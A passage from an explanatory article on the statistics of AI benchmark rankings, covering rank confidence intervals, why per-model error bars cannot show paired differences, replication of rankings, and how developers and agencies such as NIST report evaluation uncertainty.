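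Tiers based on comparisons between neighboring models also depend on which models are included. If a new model scored 35%, it would rank between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2, about 3.7 points from each. With a typical standard error, neither gap would be significant, and the top two tiers would merge without any new evidence about the models already in them.

Statisticians often handle this by testing every pair of models and giving a shared letter to any two that the tests can't distinguish. A would get the letter a, B would get both a and b, and C would get b. The letters show that A and C differ and that B can't be distinguished from either.

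### Intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a rank gives the range of places a model could truly hold in the ranking. To compute it, the analyst tests every pair of models with a family-wise correction. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

Drozdov and colleagues published discordant counts only for neighbors, so a rough calculation has to assume a standard error for the other pairs. At 2.3 points, the typical value among neighbors, the Bonferroni correction for 78 pairs requires a gap of about 7.9 points. Four of the resulting intervals are:

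| Model | Rank by score | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 | 4 to 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13 | 11 to 13 |

These intervals are wide in the middle of the ranking, where many models have similar scores, and narrow at the ends. Like the ranks themselves, they change when models join or leave the ranking. They also don't show the size of the gaps between models, so a model's first place could be certain even if its lead is too small to matter.

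### Why one error bar per model is not enough

On *Legal Research Bench*, the 95% interval is 33.8% to 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.8% to 35.7% for GLM-5.2. These intervals overlap, as do those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Among neighboring models, the paired tests found significant differences only in these two pairs, so a reader who counts every overlap as a tie would find no differences between neighbors.

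Shortening the error bars can't, in general, make them show which pairs of models differ significantly. Thirteen models have 13 error bars but 78 paired standard errors, each of which depends on how often the two models disagree. On 1,000 questions, for example, two versions of the same model might need to differ by 1.5 points for the gap to be significant, while versions of two different models might need to differ by 2.8 points.

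Bars for A, B, C and D cannot be drawn so that each pair touches exactly when its gap reaches the threshold for that pair. The arms of A and B would have to add up to 1.5 points, and so would those of C and D, so the four arms would total 3.0. But the arms of A and C would have to add up to 2.8, and so would those of B and D, which makes the total 5.6. A grid with one cell for each pair can show every comparison, and published question-level results let readers calculate the ones they need.

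### Rankings that replicate

Despite this uncertainty, rankings often change little when researchers collect new test data. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks from new images, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

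The evidence for language models is more mixed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues commissioned new problems in the style of GSM8K. The leading models did about as well on these as on GSM8K, but several other model families scored clearly lower, probably because they had partly learned the original questions. Such drops can change a model's rank. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the five models trained from R1-Distill finished in the same order on AIME'25 as on AIME'24, apart from one tie, but in a different order on AMC'23. Few of their gains were significant on AIME'24 and AIME'25.

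Scores on *Legal Research Bench* can be reliable overall even though many neighboring models are tied. The thirteen scores have a standard deviation of 9.7 points, while the chance error specific to each model is about 1.6 points. Scores on another 413 questions of the same kind should therefore have a correlation of about 0.97 with the first set. Yet the measured gaps and their errors, taken at face value, imply that about three of the twelve neighboring pairs should swap places.

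A high correlation mostly reflects models whose scores are far apart. It is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 is better at these questions than Grok 4.3, but it provides little evidence about whether Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5. Buyers choosing among the top two or three models and developers claiming a new record need to compare models whose scores are close.

### What evaluators report

Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. This is still the best count of current practice, but it stops at 2024 and doesn't separate paired tests from simple error bars.

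Error bars mean different things in different company announcements. In the examples Arawjo collected in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Scale AI described its bars only as a "range". Anthropic described some of its bars as the result of bootstrap sampling within problems, without stating the confidence level. If Anthropic resampled only within problems, those bars show prediction noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The only report Arawjo found with clearly labeled 95% intervals came from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

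The government report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) also shows 95% intervals on its chart of how often models turned a known software flaw into a working attack. By contrast, Artificial Analysis gave no interval for the one-point gap between two leading models in its October 2026 index.

NIST has drafted a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-2, to make evaluation practice more consistent. The guide is aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and its last part covers the analysis and reporting of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March.

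Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider reporting results for each question as well as totals. For uncertainty, the draft distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Reporting results for each question would help rankings the most, because anyone could then run paired tests, which can't be run from the published averages alone.

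The Princeton researchers want the guide to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of AI agents, the researchers ran each task five times.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It advises outside evaluators to consider statistical power when they choose a benchmark and decide how many questions and runs to use. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding when one model has beaten another.
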